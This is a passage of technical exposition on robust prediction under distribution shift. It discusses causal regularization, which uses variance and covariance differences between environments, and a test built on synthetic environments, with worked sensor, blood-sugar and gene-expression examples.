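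No test on the old data can show that the next shift will lie in those directions. In the earlier example, a sensor reading X₂ helps to predict blood sugar. If two hospitals differ only in how noisy their sensors are, all the averages are the same at both, so every γ gives the same coefficients. The checks pass, but the prediction is the ordinary one, with no protection against a worse sensor.

In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) compare variances and covariances between two environments as well as averages. Their objective is the average squared error of the two environments plus a penalty, again weighted by γ, on coefficients in the directions where the environments differ. It equals the worst squared error over all distributions whose matrix of second moments (the average squares and products of X and Y) stays below a bound that grows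 with γ. The proof requires only that these moments are finite, so it does not need a linear or causal model.

In the sensor example, suppose the sensor errors at the two hospitals have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. A γ of about 22 extends protection to a standard deviation of 3. The prediction becomes 0.9X₁ + 0.1X₂, and its worst mean squared error up to that limit is 0.9. With normal errors, a half-width of 1.56 gives at least 90% coverage for every sensor up to the same limit, compared with the 1.64 needed when using X₁ alone. But no γ protects against a change in the noise of Y itself, because that noise is the same at both hospitals.

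Unlabelled records can show that a new hospital is outside the bound if its inputs vary too much, but, as with the balls around the old environments, they cannot show that it is inside. Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, which reuses the two old environments and so cannot show how far the next one will shift.

The bound can fail to cover even the training environments. Suppose Y = X + ε, and the variances of X and ε are both 1 at one hospital and both 2 at another. As γ grows, the coefficient tends to 1, which gives squared errors of 1 and 2 at the two hospitals. For that coefficient, the bound on the squared error is the average of the two, 1.5, for every γ, so the noisier hospital is never in the protected class. A user can check for this problem by comparing the errors at the two hospitals.

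Berarducci and colleagues tested the method on human retinal cells, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. They trained on undisturbed cells and on cells with one of four genes altered, then tested on 417 other interventions. With all 12,605 training cells, ordinary regression had the lower error in 75.3% of the test environments, though usually by little. Only 198 of the 417 interventions were in the protected class, by an approximate classification. With just 100 cells from each training environment, ordinary regression had the lower error in only 22.8% of the test environments. Part of the method's advantage in small samples probably comes from steadier estimates.

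The result can be called causal only under further assumptions about all the environments of interest. The average outcome given its direct causes must stay the same across them, and so must the average product of each input with the remaining error. In one simulation where an intervention acted directly on the outcome, the coefficients tended to 0.44 and −0.92, while the causal effects were 1 and 0.

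Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, ask what a single environment can reveal. They create artificial environments by making some predicted values more common and others rarer. If the mean squared error is the same at every predicted value, it is also the same in all these artificial environments. This condition is testable:

1. Fit a prediction function on one part of the data.
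2. Sort the remaining cases by predicted value.
3. For each cutoff, compare the total squared error of the cases below it with what their number would suggest if errors were equally large everywhere.
4. Combine the squared differences into one statistic, and reject the condition if it is too large.

If the condition holds, an interval of ±3.16√R has at least 90% coverage at every predicted value. This protects against changes in the mix of predictions, but not against changes in the distribution of Y given X.

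The method penalises departures from the condition when fitting the model. In a linear simulation, Y depended on one input and influenced another. Ordinary regression used both inputs, and its squared error rose from 2.86 in training to between 8.93 and 13.86 when Y's effect on the second input changed. With a strong penalty, the error was about 4.01 in training and stayed there after every change.

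The noise in this simulation also shows that squared error is a poor guide to coverage. The noise clusters tightly around −2 and 2, so an interval of ±2.13 around the causal prediction covers 90% of cases, but one of ±1.90 covers only 16%.

Yang and colleagues chose that noise because their method cannot separate causal from ordinary predictions when all the variables are jointly normal. In that case, the errors of ordinary regression are independent of the inputs, so ordinary regression meets the condition exactly. The prediction from both inputs in the sensor example therefore meets the condition, even though it fails once the hospital buys cheaper sensors.
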